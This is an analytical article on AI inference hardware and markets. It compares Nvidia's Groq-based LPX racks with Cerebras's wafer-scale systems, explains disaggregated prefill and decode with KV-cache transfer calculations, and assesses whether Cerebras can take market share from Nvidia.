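Groq calls its chip a language processing unit, or LPU. It takes the opposite approach to SRAM from Cerebras, connecting many chips of ordinary size. To limit the delays this causes, Groq's compiler, the program that turns a model into instructions, sets what every chip will do in each clock cycle before the model runs, according to the trade publication StorageReview. Message arrival times are therefore fixed in advance, so the chips don't lose time coordinating.

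### What Nvidia built from it

At its GTC conference in March 2026, Nvidia introduced the Groq 3 LPX, a rack with 256 LPUs that works alongside racks of its new Rubin GPUs. The table compares it with a CS-4 rack, using Nvidia's published specifications for each LPU and ServeTheHome's figure for the LPX rack's computing speed. The CS-4's computing speed is an estimate, calculated as twice the WSE-3's speed when no multiplications are skipped.

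| | Groq 3 LPX rack, 256 chips | CS-4 rack, three wafers |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 128 GB | 132 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 38 PB/s | 130 PB/s |
| Operations per second | 315 quadrillion | about 94 quadrillion |
| Operations per byte read | 8 | 0.7 |
| Links out of each chip or wafer | 2.5 TB/s | 0.3 TB/s |

The racks hold almost the same amount of SRAM, but Cerebras's has over three times the memory bandwidth. Groq's chips do far more arithmetic for each byte they read, so about four users can share each read of one-byte weights before compute becomes the limit. A single Groq LPU can also exchange data with its neighbours eight times as fast as a CS-4 wafer can with everything outside it.

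Nvidia uses those links to get around the shortage of SRAM. The Rubin GPUs do all the prefill, and during decode they keep the KV cache in their HBM and compute attention. The LPUs run the rest of each layer, including the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. ABI Research contrasts this with a system from SambaNova and Intel, in which SambaNova's chips can handle all of decode or even the whole request. Nvidia's split resembles the one SemiAnalysis suggested for Cerebras and has the same drawback, which is that data has to pass between the two kinds of chip at every layer.

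The LPX went into full production in August. 凤凰网's *英伟达宣布Groq 3 LPX全面投产* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured 3,400 tokens per second on Google's Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens, and that this was the fastest result for that model so far. The model has 31 billion weights. If the whole rack took part and stored each weight in one byte, its memory bandwidth would allow about 1.2 million tokens per second. Delays other than reading weights from memory therefore limit Groq's chips, as they do Cerebras's wafer.

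Cerebras had announced 4,400 tokens per second for the CS-4 a week earlier, but on GPT-OSS-120B, so the two numbers don't show which system is faster. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* also reports Nvidia's claim that the LPX is four times as fast as the closest alternative. 凤凰网 describes the alternatives only as recent competing platforms, so the claim is as hard to check as Cerebras's own multiples.

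Nvidia improved its GPUs at the same time. It reported that a Vera Rubin rack produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the earlier GB300 rack in a SemiAnalysis test that imitates coding agents' work. Even a small part of that best-case gain would make GPUs much cheaper at the speeds most customers buy.

### What the deal concedes

Nvidia has conceded that GPUs with HBM aren't the best machines for the fastest decode. According to 凤凰网, it presents the LPX as making up for GPUs' weakness at generating tokens with very little delay. In 2025, Nvidia said it would use a specialized chip, the Rubin CPX, for prefill and leave decode to ordinary Rubin GPUs. After the Groq deal, it used a specialized chip for decode instead.

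Cerebras took the deal as proof that it had been right, writing in *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026) that Nvidia had spent $20 billion "to catch up". But Nvidia invested in Groq's SRAM-based design, which uses small chips rather than whole wafers. If those chips can match the CS-4 on large models, the hardest part of Cerebras's engineering was unnecessary. The price is weak evidence for Cerebras's claim, since it also covered a team of engineers.

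Nvidia also hasn't conceded that most inference needs this kind of speed. It suggested that customers put about 25% of their computing into racks with Groq's chips and use only GPUs for the rest, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA GTC 2026 Day 1*. Andrew Feldman of Cerebras countered that fast inference would grow to 60% or 80%. ServeTheHome describes the LPX as an optional addition, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference* repeats Nvidia's pitch for a new tier of "ultra-premium" inference.

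### One request on two machines

Both Nvidia's LPX and Cerebras's new systems depend on disaggregated inference, which runs prefill and decode on different machines. When one machine does both, a long new prompt can delay answers other users are already receiving. In an example from Cerebras, a typical request takes half a second, but one in twenty takes at least three seconds because it has to wait behind another user's prompt.

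With GPUs for prefill and wafers for decode, a request goes through four steps.

1. A scheduler receives the request. It checks whether any machine already holds the KV cache for part of the prompt, and picks a GPU and a decode machine that have room.

2. The GPU reads the prompt and builds the KV cache.

3. The network copies the cache to the decode machine. Cerebras uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which moves data straight from one machine's memory to another's without going through their main processors.

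4. The decode machine writes the answer one token at a time and extends its copy of the cache as it goes.

The idea is older than these products and doesn't need two kinds of chip. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) cites DistServe, a 2024 study that found separating the stages helps a service meet its targets for both the time to the first token and the speed of the tokens that follow. An operator can also size the two groups of machines separately, adding GPUs when prompts get longer or decode machines when answers do.

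### Moving the cache

The third step is new work that a single machine doesn't have to do. Llama 3.3 70B shows how large it can be. For every token, each of the model's 80 layers stores a key and a value, two lists of numbers that attention uses later. Each list has eight parts, called heads, of 128 numbers. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, one token takes up

80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 lists × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

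or about 0.33 megabytes. A prompt of 100,000 tokens therefore produces a cache of about 33 gigabytes. A network link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 gigabytes per second, so the transfer takes

33 gigabytes ÷ 50 gigabytes per second ≈ 0.7 seconds

At Cerebras's advertised speed for this model, the wafers could generate about 1,600 tokens in that time. For a short answer, the user would wait longer for the cache than for the text.

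The cache also has to fit in SRAM once it arrives. At two bytes per weight, Llama needs four wafers, which have 176 gigabytes of SRAM in total. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, which leaves room for only one such request.

Using several links in parallel shortens the wait, because each CS-3 can take in 150 gigabytes per second, three times what one such link carries. The system can also overlap the transfer with the computation. Once the GPUs have finished the first layer for the whole prompt, the network can send that layer's share of the cache while they work on the second. Each layer's share is about 410 megabytes and takes 8 milliseconds to send over one link.

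Reading this prompt takes roughly 27 quadrillion operations, about half of them for attention. Eight GPUs, each performing 2.25 quadrillion operations per second, would need at least 1.5 seconds, or 19 milliseconds per layer. The network would easily keep up, and the user would wait only 8 milliseconds for the last layer's data instead of 0.7 seconds. With many more GPUs on the same prompt, the computation could finish first, making the single link the bottleneck.

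Caching saves even more for coding agents, which repeatedly send the same growing conversation. If a test program adds 5,000 tokens to an agent's 95,000-token history, and the GPUs and wafers both still have the earlier cache, the GPUs need to process only the new tokens. The network then carries 1.6 gigabytes in about 0.03 seconds. But the cache for tokens the wafers wrote is at first only on the wafers, so the system has to copy it back or have the GPUs recompute it. The system also has to keep the cache outside the SRAM while a tool runs.

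Newer models make the transfer much easier. Kimi K3 has about 40 times as many weights as Llama, but its cache for 100,000 tokens, including the summaries from its linear-attention layers, is roughly 3 gigabytes. One link could move that in 0.06 seconds.

### Five times more from the same wafers

On 14 November 2026, Cerebras switched on disaggregated inference for its shared GPT-OSS-120B service, with AMD Instinct GPUs processing the prompts and CS-3 systems generating the answers. Cerebras measured a fivefold rise in throughput per megawatt, with no change in output speed, according to Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*.

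A gain that large suggests the wafers had been spending most of their time on prompts. If prefill took up a share f of their time, and the GPUs add a fraction g to the power that the wafers use, then

gain per megawatt = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) × (1 + g))

A fivefold gain requires f to be 80% even if the GPUs use no power, and 84% if they add a quarter to the wafers' power. The true share may be somewhat lower, because decode may also run more efficiently without interruptions. But a high share fits the long prompts that coding tools send and the MeshRT study's finding that GPUs read prompts faster than wafers.

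The result is hard to reconcile with Cerebras's claim to investors that the wafer would be fastest at both stages. Even if the wafer were fastest for a single prompt, it would still be an expensive way to run prefill on millions of them. Cerebras evidently knew this before the IPO, since its prospectus included the plan to use Amazon's chips for prefill.

The fivefold figure is also relative to Cerebras's own earlier service, not to GPUs. It doesn't improve the estimates for Kimi K3, which already assumed that the wafers were used only for decoding.

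### AWS, AMD and Nvidia

Cerebras announced three such pairings in 2026, each with a different company's chips for prefill.

| | Amazon Web Services | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 13 March | 23 July | 1 December |
| Prefill | Trainium3 | Instinct GPUs, in Helios racks | GB300 NVL72 racks |
| Decode | CS-3 | CS-3 | CS-3, later CS-4 and CS-5 |
| Network | Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter | not named at launch | RDMA over Ethernet |
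| Where customers get it | Amazon Bedrock | Cerebras's cloud first | Cerebras's cloud and customers' own data centres |
| Claimed gain over wafers alone | 5 times the fast tokens in the same hardware footprint | up to 5 times the tokens per watt | more tokens per megawatt, no figure |

The AWS system came first. Amazon (2026) said it would launch within a couple of months, and David Brown, a vice president at AWS, promised inference "an order of magnitude faster" than what was available. Any such speedup would have to come from the wafers, because splitting the work mainly adds capacity. StorageNewsletter's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026) reprints the companies' claim of five times more high-speed token capacity in the same hardware footprint. Cerebras called this an expectation in its own post two weeks later. In November, eight months after the announcement, Talpade still listed AWS among the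 early-access partners for disaggregated inference.

AMD (2026) gave the same multiple for its pairing. According to a footnote, it came from modelling with Kimi K2.6 at similar speeds per user. Cerebras's November measurement then supported the estimate, though on a much smaller model. eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips* noted that the companies didn't say which network would connect the machines.

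Two different chips, two models and two ways of counting all led to a factor of five, which is a little suspicious. The innocent explanation is that the gain depends mostly on how much prefill the wafers no longer have to do, and very little on whose chips do it instead. If so, Cerebras can switch suppliers easily, and each supplier has little bargaining power.

Cerebras designed its software with that in mind. A partner can take the complete package, in which open-source programs such as vLLM or SGLang run the prefill. Or it can take only the decode part and connect its own scheduler and prefill software, Talpade explains. Either way, Cerebras's KV Portal program moves the cache between the machines.

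The AMD deal also cost AMD far less than Groq cost Nvidia. As Amir (2026) puts it in the headline of *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode*, AMD "just partnered for it instead". But AMD doesn't control the technology, so Cerebras was free to make the same arrangement with Nvidia, and did so four months later.

### The December agreement

Cerebras and Nvidia announced a "multiyear strategic collaboration" on 1 December 2026 at Nvidia's GTC conference in Washington. They describe the first product as a reference design, a plan that data-centre operators can follow to connect GB300 racks and CS-3 systems in one cluster.

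The scheduler, Nvidia's open-source program Dynamo, sends each request to machines that already hold part of its cache, moves caches between faster and slower memory, and decides when each request runs, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026). Cerebras's KVPortal runs on the Nvidia GPUs and sends the finished cache to the wafers.

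Cerebras expected to offer the system through its cloud before the end of 2026. The companies said installations in customers' data centres had already begun, but named no customers. They didn't disclose financial terms, so outsiders don't know whether either company has promised to buy anything from the other.

The companies also published no speeds. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) points out that the effect on a site's power depends on how many GPU racks the wafers need, which the companies haven't disclosed. A GB300 rack draws about 135 kilowatts in one manufacturer's version, as much as five CS-3 systems at their maximum of 27 kilowatts each. A rack that could serve 20 CS-3 systems would add a quarter to their power use, but one that could serve only five would double it, and most of the gain per megawatt might disappear.

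For 2027, the companies plan versions with Vera Rubin racks and with the CS-4 and CS-5. They are also exploring three closer connections:

- NVLink Fusion, which opens the fast links between Nvidia's GPUs to other companies' chips.
- MGX, Nvidia's open design for racks.
- Attention–FFN disaggregation, which splits each layer during decode. GPUs would compute attention, and the wafers would run the feed-forward network (FFN), the part of the layer that contains the experts.

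The last of these would ease the wafers' memory shortage and give them almost the same job that Groq's chips do in Nvidia's own system. The wafers' slow outside links are a handicap in that job, which may be one reason Cerebras is interested in NVLink.

### How investors and analysts took it

On 30 November, Cerebras's shares closed about 46% below the IPO price of $185, which valued the company at about $24 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The shares rose by as much as about 26% the next day on news of the partnership, and 第一财经's *Cerebras与英伟达达成AI推理合作，股价大涨17.29%* (2026) gives a closing gain of 17.29%. They were still more than a third below the IPO price.

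Tom O'Malley, an analyst at Barclays, wrote that the agreement further disproved the view that Cerebras's product was "a flash in the pan" or technically flawed, and that it would open up more customers. Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) quotes his note, along with a more cautious comment from the investment site GuruFocus that the deal validated the technology but wasn't yet revenue. Both points seem right. Unlike most investors, Nvidia's engineers could test a CS-3 properly before putting their company's name next to it, but a reference design doesn't commit anyone to buying a wafer.

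### Rival, supplier or component?

Nvidia may now accept wafers for the most expensive part of the market. The companies say the system "addresses the premium range of the inference market". Nvidia had its own SRAM product and did not need to say this about a competitor's machine, so the statement is some evidence that it does.

Still, Nvidia gave up very little by making it. It continues to sell the LPX, which it designed to work with Vera Rubin, while the first system with Cerebras uses the older GB300. Customers who already own GB300 racks can produce fast answers without replacing them. Nvidia never said that the wafer is faster than Groq's chips. When Vera Rubin joins the Cerebras design in 2027, customers will be able to choose either the wafer or the LPX for the same GPUs.

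The timing suggests a more defensive motive. Cerebras said in November that it planned to use disaggregated inference across hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2027, and AMD's GPUs were already doing the prefill. Every wafer Cerebras installed would soon create some demand for a competitor's GPUs. By working with Cerebras, Nvidia can compete for those sales whether or not its own SRAM chip succeeds.

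Cerebras has arguably become a component in Nvidia's system. Peddie (2026), in *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*, notes that two companies with rival answers to AI computing "now share a rack plan". Nvidia's software assigns the work, and the closer connections planned for later would also make Cerebras depend on Nvidia's links and rack designs. An operator can move GPUs to other jobs when demand changes, but a wafer makes economic sense only for fast decode, so its owner is more exposed if the premium market turns out to be small.

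But Cerebras's dependence on Nvidia is limited for now. Dynamo is open source, Cerebras controls the program that moves the cache, and it has AMD and Amazon as alternatives. In its own cloud, Cerebras is the customer and Nvidia is one of several suppliers. Cerebras would probably also receive most of the hardware spending in a shared cluster. At the prices that Xie and colleagues use, one GB300 rack costs about as much as five CS-3 systems, so in a cluster with one rack for every 20 CS-3s, about four fifths of the hardware budget would go to Cerebras. That share would fall to half if each rack could serve only five CS-3s.

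In March, Cerebras argued that letting different chips compete at each stage "starts to chip away at NVIDIA's end-to-end dominance". That may still happen. A customer who would once have bought only GPUs can now buy wafers for half of the job, with Nvidia's approval. But that customer no longer has to leave Nvidia to get fast answers, and Nvidia may value that more than the decode work it loses.

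The companies say they are making the market bigger. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre computing business, said the system "expands the opportunity for agentic services", and Sean Lie, Cerebras's chief technology officer, said that "the whole ecosystem benefits". The system could expand the market by making fast answers cheaper. If GPUs let each wafer serve several times as many users, Cerebras can lower its prices, and some people who now settle for slow answers may switch. Cerebras would then sell more wafers, and Nvidia would sell more GPUs to go with them. How many more depends on prices that neither company has announced.

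## Can Cerebras take market share from Nvidia?

Cerebras will probably grow fast without taking noticeable market share from Nvidia. If its revenue triples in 2027, as it forecasts, it will hold about 0.7% of the market it competes in. Most of that growth would come from delivering capacity that OpenAI ordered before the IPO, so it wouldn't show that customers are leaving Nvidia.

### The size of the two companies

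Cerebras's revenue in 2025 was $510 million. Nvidia reported about $194 billion of data-centre revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, or roughly $530 million a day, so Cerebras made slightly less in a year than Nvidia's data-centre business made in an average day. For 2026 Cerebras forecasts core revenue of $940 million to $960 million, which is less than two days of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the same rate.

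To size the total market, Cerebras gave investors a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of $251 billion in 2025 and $672 billion in 2029, which covers training hardware and the part of the inference market open to Cerebras. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is about 77% of the 2025 figure, but this is only a rough guide to its market share because the revenue includes networking equipment and some chips for other work. The chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centres are also hard to count in any such estimate, because they have no sale price.

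The table compares forecasts of Cerebras's revenue with the size of that market, assuming the market grows at a steady rate between the two Bloomberg figures and for one year after the later one.

| Year | Cerebras's revenue | Market | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.51 billion | $251 billion | 0.2% |
| 2026 | $0.95 billion (company forecast) | $321 billion | 0.3% |
| 2027 | $2.85 billion (if revenue triples) | $411 billion | 0.7% |
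| 2028 | $8 billion (Morgan Stanley) | $525 billion | 1.5% |
| 2030 | $19.7 billion (analysts' consensus) | $860 billion | 2.3% |

The research firm Sacra reported the Morgan Stanley forecast, and says the bank expects most of the $8 billion to come from OpenAI. That fits OpenAI's agreement to pay Cerebras more than $20 billion over terms of three to four years, which is at least $5 billion to $7 billion a year with all 750 megawatts running. Kansal (2026) of S&P Global reports the 2030 figure, which is the average of analysts' forecasts in June. To reach it, Cerebras would have to more than double its revenue every year for four years, and it would still have less than 2.5% of the market.

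### What analysts expected

When Cerebras went public, Holger Mueller of Constellation Research called it a "viable alternative" to Nvidia, while the brokerage D.A. Davidson considered its chip a niche product. Both can be right, because customers who want very fast answers may find the wafer a good substitute for GPUs but may be only a small part of the market.

SemiAnalysis had changed its mind by then. The day before trading began, Xie and colleagues wrote that until six months earlier they had thought the wafer had technical weaknesses, despite its bold design. Cerebras sold the same WSE-3 throughout those six months, but demand for fast tokens had grown, including at SemiAnalysis itself, and OpenAI had placed its order. Their change of mind is good evidence that a market for speed had appeared, but it doesn't mean the wafer's memory limits had gone away.

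Investment banks began to publish ratings on Cerebras in June. Banks that sell a company's shares customarily wait a few weeks before issuing research on it, and several of the analysts who cover Cerebras work for banks that sold its shares. Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Barclays and UBS led the offering, and Mizuho and Needham also took part. Their analysts aren't supposed to favour a client, but the banks have an obvious interest in the success of shares they have just sold at $185.

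Kansal's note of 18 June was more cautious than the banks' ratings. The shares had already fallen 31% from their high, and Kansal questioned whether the wafer could stay efficient as models grew. By August Cerebras was running one of OpenAI's frontier models, so the open question is the cost of serving many users with long requests.

Mizuho and Needham both published price targets of $300 for Cerebras after its second-quarter results in August. A price target is a bank's estimate of where the shares will trade in about a year. Mizuho lowered its target from $310 and kept its "outperform" rating (Edgeman, 2026, *Mizuho Lowers Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Price Target to $300.00*). Needham repeated its "buy" rating on 19 August, the day after Cerebras announced the CS-4 (Sanders, 2026, *Cerebras Systems’ (CBRS) Buy Rating Reiterated at Needham & Company LLC*).

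On 1 December, the day of the Nvidia deal, 13 analysts rated Cerebras a "buy" on average, with a median price target of $207, according to BNN Bloomberg. That was more than twice the previous day's closing price. Tom O'Malley of Barclays, a lead underwriter of Cerebras's IPO, wrote a favourable note about the deal. GuruFocus, which had no part in the IPO, gave Cerebras 19 out of 100 on its own scale and described it as a loss-making company with a short trading record, according to Inquisitr.

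An analyst can also rate Cerebras a "buy" without expecting Nvidia to lose much business. For example, the analyst might expect Cerebras's stock price to double because its revenue will triple, and still expect Nvidia to keep nearly all of its sales.

### Does CUDA protect Nvidia?

Engineers program Nvidia's GPUs with a software platform called CUDA. They have written AI software on it for almost two decades, so a company that switches to another chip may have to rewrite and retest a lot of code. For this reason, many AI chip makers have had few customers despite respectable hardware.

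CUDA matters much less to a customer who rents inference. The customer's program sends text to a provider and gets text back, usually through an interface that many providers have copied from OpenAI. Switching to Cerebras can mean changing only a web address, an API key and the name of the model. Because the customer never programs the chip, Cerebras's shift from selling machines to selling cloud service removes most of the CUDA lock-in for its buyers.

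Cerebras still has to adapt the software for every model it offers, and the wafer's unusual design makes that harder. MeshRT reports this difficulty with batching and with mixture-of-experts models. A customer whose model Cerebras hasn't adapted has to stay on GPUs. The standard interface that lets Cerebras get around Nvidia's lock-in also makes Cerebras just as easy to leave. A developer who came for speed can switch to a fast GPU service in an afternoon if the price is better.

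OpenAI's use of the wafers is the best evidence on whether Cerebras can take market share from Nvidia. OpenAI runs a few models for an enormous number of users and employs engineers who can write software for any chip. The cost of adapting a model is tiny next to its $20 billion contract, so CUDA didn't prevent the purchase. A hospital or bank that runs dozens of modified models on its own machines would probably face much higher adaptation costs relative to its spending on chips, and there are many more organizations like that than like OpenAI.

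Cerebras also argues that training on its machines takes less code. According to Sacra, training a model with 175 billion weights on 4,000 GPUs might take 20,000 lines of code, while the same job on Cerebras takes 565. The wafer does make training simpler, because Cerebras's software can treat many machines as one. But most GPU users get those 20,000 lines from free libraries that others maintain, so the comparison overstates how much work they would save.

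### Scarce parts and TSMC

Nvidia buys so many chips and components that suppliers tend to serve it first. Cerebras says it avoids the supplies that are hardest to get, and lists three in its second-quarter results: HBM, TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and CoWoS, the packaging method TSMC uses to join a GPU to its HBM. It also reported that it had secured the wafers it needed and that three contract manufacturers, Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS, had added production lines for it.

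This is a real advantage during a shortage, because some customers will buy a wafer if they can have it sooner than a GPU.

Disaggregated inference reduces Cerebras's advantage in the HBM shortage. When AMD's or Nvidia's GPUs process the prompts, each new group of wafers needs some GPUs beside it, and those GPUs use HBM. Cerebras needs fewer GPUs than a service that runs entirely on them, but the shortage still affects it. It also competes with other companies for buildings and power, which limit its cloud sales more than chips do.

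Cerebras still depends on TSMC to make every wafer. The OpenAI order needs at most 30,000 wafers over three years, worth about $600 million at an ordinary price of $20,000 each. That's a small order for TSMC, which could easily fit it in but could also put a bigger customer's order first. Nvidia depends on TSMC as well, so an earthquake or a war in Taiwan would hurt both companies, but a dispute over scarce capacity would mostly hurt Cerebras.

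### One chip for everything, or one for speed

GPUs keep their value if demand for one kind of work disappears, while the wafer's commercial case now rests almost entirely on fast decode. A buyer of wafers is betting that people will keep paying for speed and that the next generation of models will suit the wafer as well as the current one does.

A specialised chip can succeed if its market is large enough. Nvidia suggested in March that customers put about 25% of their computing into racks with Groq's SRAM chips. If inference makes up half of the $672 billion market in 2029 and a quarter of inference spending goes on fast decode, the niche would be worth $84 billion a year. Morgan Stanley's forecast of $8 billion for 2028 is less than a tenth of that. So even if D.A. Davidson's description is correct, it doesn't limit Cerebras to being a small company. The bigger threat to Cerebras in this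 niche is Nvidia's LPX, along with other chips that keep their models in SRAM.

Feldman expects fast inference to reach 60% or 80% of the market. It would need to reach roughly that share for Cerebras to displace GPUs rather than work beside them, and Cerebras's agreement with Nvidia suggests it isn't planning to displace them soon.

### Results since the IPO

Cerebras reports revenue both under GAAP, the standard American accounting rules, and as core revenue, which it adjusts for warrants and reimbursed data-centre costs. The two figures moved in opposite directions in the second quarter of 2026.

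| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP revenue | $193.4 million | $180.1 million | $210.8 million | – |
| Core revenue | $191.3 million | $209.9 million | $230.9 million | $310–330 million |
| Core growth over a year | 92% | 103% | 70% | about 81–93% |
| Hardware (GAAP) | $110.6 million | $54.1 million | $68.9 million | – |
| Cloud and other services (GAAP) | $82.8 million | $126.0 million | $141.9 million | – |

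Wheatley reported that Cerebras's third-quarter core revenue beat analysts' consensus forecast by about 8%. 24/7 Wall St. reported a miss because it compared GAAP revenue of $210.8 million with the $214.7 million consensus. That consensus almost certainly referred to core revenue, since Cerebras had forecast core revenue of $214 million to $216 million.

Cerebras lost $477 million on its operations in the second quarter under GAAP, but $377 million of that was stock-based pay, most of it tied to the IPO. On the core measure, it lost 16% of revenue that quarter and 14% in the third, compared with its forecast of 23% to 25%. Stock-based pay costs shareholders by reducing their share of the company, but the portion tied to the IPO won't recur every quarter.

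Cerebras is turning into a cloud company. Hardware brought in 70% of its revenue in 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 cloud and other services brought in 67%. It's less clear that hardware sales are shrinking, as the headlines suggested. In the second quarter they fell 23% from a year earlier under GAAP, after a $28 million reduction for warrants, but rose 17% on the core measure, which excludes that reduction. In the third quarter, GAAP hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. If hardware bore the same share of the warrant reduction as in the second quarter, hardware sales before the reduction were about $92 million, a drop of 5%.

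So far Cerebras has beaten its forecasts. In June, analysts expected core revenue of $832 million for 2026. Cerebras forecast $880 million to $890 million in August and raised that forecast by about $65 million in November.

Tripling core revenue in 2027 is much harder. Core revenue grew by 10% in each of the last two reported quarters, and it has to grow by nearly 40% in one quarter to reach the fourth-quarter forecast. It would then have to grow by about 35% in each quarter of 2027 to reach $2.85 billion for the year, ending at over $1 billion a quarter. A cloud business can grow in jumps like these because revenue arrives when a data centre opens, but this also means that one late opening can make it miss its target for the year.

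### Whose orders are in the backlog?

The backlog, which accountants call remaining performance obligations, is contracted revenue that Cerebras has yet to earn. It was $24.6 billion at the end of 2025, $25.4 billion in June and $26.1 billion at the end of September.

Feldman said only that OpenAI accounts for a significant portion of the backlog. A rough estimate is at least three quarters, if Cerebras values the contract and the backlog in the same way. OpenAI's contract is worth more than $20 billion, and Cerebras's entire revenue from cloud and other services in the first nine months of 2026 was $351 million, so OpenAI can't have used up much of the contract yet.

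The other customers' orders are easier to see in the change in backlog. Over nine months the backlog grew by $1.5 billion while Cerebras earned $584 million, so it signed at most about $2.1 billion of new business, roughly a tenth of OpenAI's order. Wheatley infers from the small increase that the recent deals with cloud companies are small. That may be true of some, but the September figure can't include Microsoft's agreement, which dates from October. Cerebras expects to be on Amazon Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027 and on Oracle's cloud during that year. How much either company buys may depend on how many of its customers choose the fast option.

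At the end of 2025, Cerebras expected to earn about 15% of its backlog, or $3.7 billion, by the end of 2027. The revenue forecasts for 2026 and 2027 add up to $3.8 billion, so Cerebras could triple its revenue almost entirely by delivering what it had sold before the IPO. That would be an achievement in construction and manufacturing, but very little evidence of whether other customers prefer its machines to Nvidia's.

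### The share price

Cerebras's shares have fallen through most of this growth.

| Date | Share price | Reaction to the news that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May, first close | $311.07 | – |
| 23 June | $227.34 | down 11% after first-quarter results |
| 12 August | about $262 | down 16% after second-quarter results |
| 12 November | about $165 | up about 17% after third-quarter results |
| 30 November | about $100 | up 17% on the Nvidia deal |
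| 1 December | about $117 | – |

The June price comes from MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The August price is calculated from Edgeman's report that Mizuho's $300 target was 14.48% above the last close. By 12 November the shares had fallen about 47% since their debut, to about $165 if measured from the first day's close. They rose after the third-quarter results, but by the end of the month they had fallen well below their price before the results.

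Cerebras's shares fell after both its first- and second-quarter results, although it lost only four cents a share in the first quarter, when analysts had expected a loss of 14 cents, and beat all its core forecasts in the second. *Cerebras shares plummet 16% after results fail to impress investors* attributes the second fall, in August, to pressure on Cerebras to show that it can grow profitably. It adds that any slowdown in orders would deepen doubts about whether Cerebras can gain share from Nvidia, which by August had Groq's technology.

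Much of the fall corrected a very high starting price. At the first close, investors paid about 80 times the revenue that analysts expected for 2026, and on 30 November they paid about 25 times the company's own, higher forecast. The shares were still expensive on 1 December, at 53 times the profit expected over the next 12 months, compared with 25 times for AMD and just under 10 for Nvidia, according to BNN Bloomberg. Cerebras still has to grow several times over to justify that price, and investors evidently expect it to. *Cerebras-Aktie* (2026), a German investment article, asked on 2 December whether the jump was enough to outweigh the company's losses and its dependence on a few customers.

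### Taking Nvidia's sales or finding new ones

Cerebras can gain market share without taking sales from Nvidia if the market is growing and Cerebras gets some of the growth. By the Bloomberg estimate, the market should grow by about $90 billion in 2027. If Cerebras triples its revenue that year, it would add $1.9 billion, or about 2% of the market's growth.

Some Cerebras customers, such as CrowdStrike, represent new demand, because a slower service would be no use to them. Others probably would have used GPUs. Cerebras signed cloud agreements this year with Cognition and Lovable, which make AI coding tools and can run on either kind of chip. OpenAI falls between these two groups, because it wanted speed but was also short of computing power of every kind and was buying GPUs at the same time.

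During a shortage, Nvidia loses little when a customer switches to Cerebras. If OpenAI buys wafers instead of GPUs, Nvidia can sell those GPUs to the next company in the queue. Cerebras will only begin to compete for Nvidia's existing sales when Nvidia has chips left over.

Nvidia could also lose less than Cerebras's revenue figures suggest. Two thirds of Cerebras's revenue now comes from cloud and other services, and the price of a cloud service covers electricity, buildings and staff as well as chips. If the same customer had rented GPUs, only part of the money would have reached Nvidia. Even if Cerebras's entire $2.85 billion in 2027 came out of Nvidia's sales, it would equal about 1.5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its last full fiscal year. Under the December agreement, some of Cerebras's growth will bring Nvidia new orders for GPUs. Nvidia's shares rose about 3% on the day of the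 announcement, according to Inquisitr, so investors don't seem to have thought that Nvidia was conceding anything.

Cerebras could affect Nvidia more through prices than through lost sales. If competition in fast inference forced Nvidia to cut its data-centre prices by 1%, Nvidia would lose about $1.9 billion a year, twice what Cerebras expects to sell in 2026. Nvidia had no need to cut prices while customers were waiting for GPUs. But it agreed to pay a reported $20 billion for Groq's technology and staff, about 39 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. This suggests Nvidia takes the fast inference market more seriously than Cerebras's current share of it would justify.
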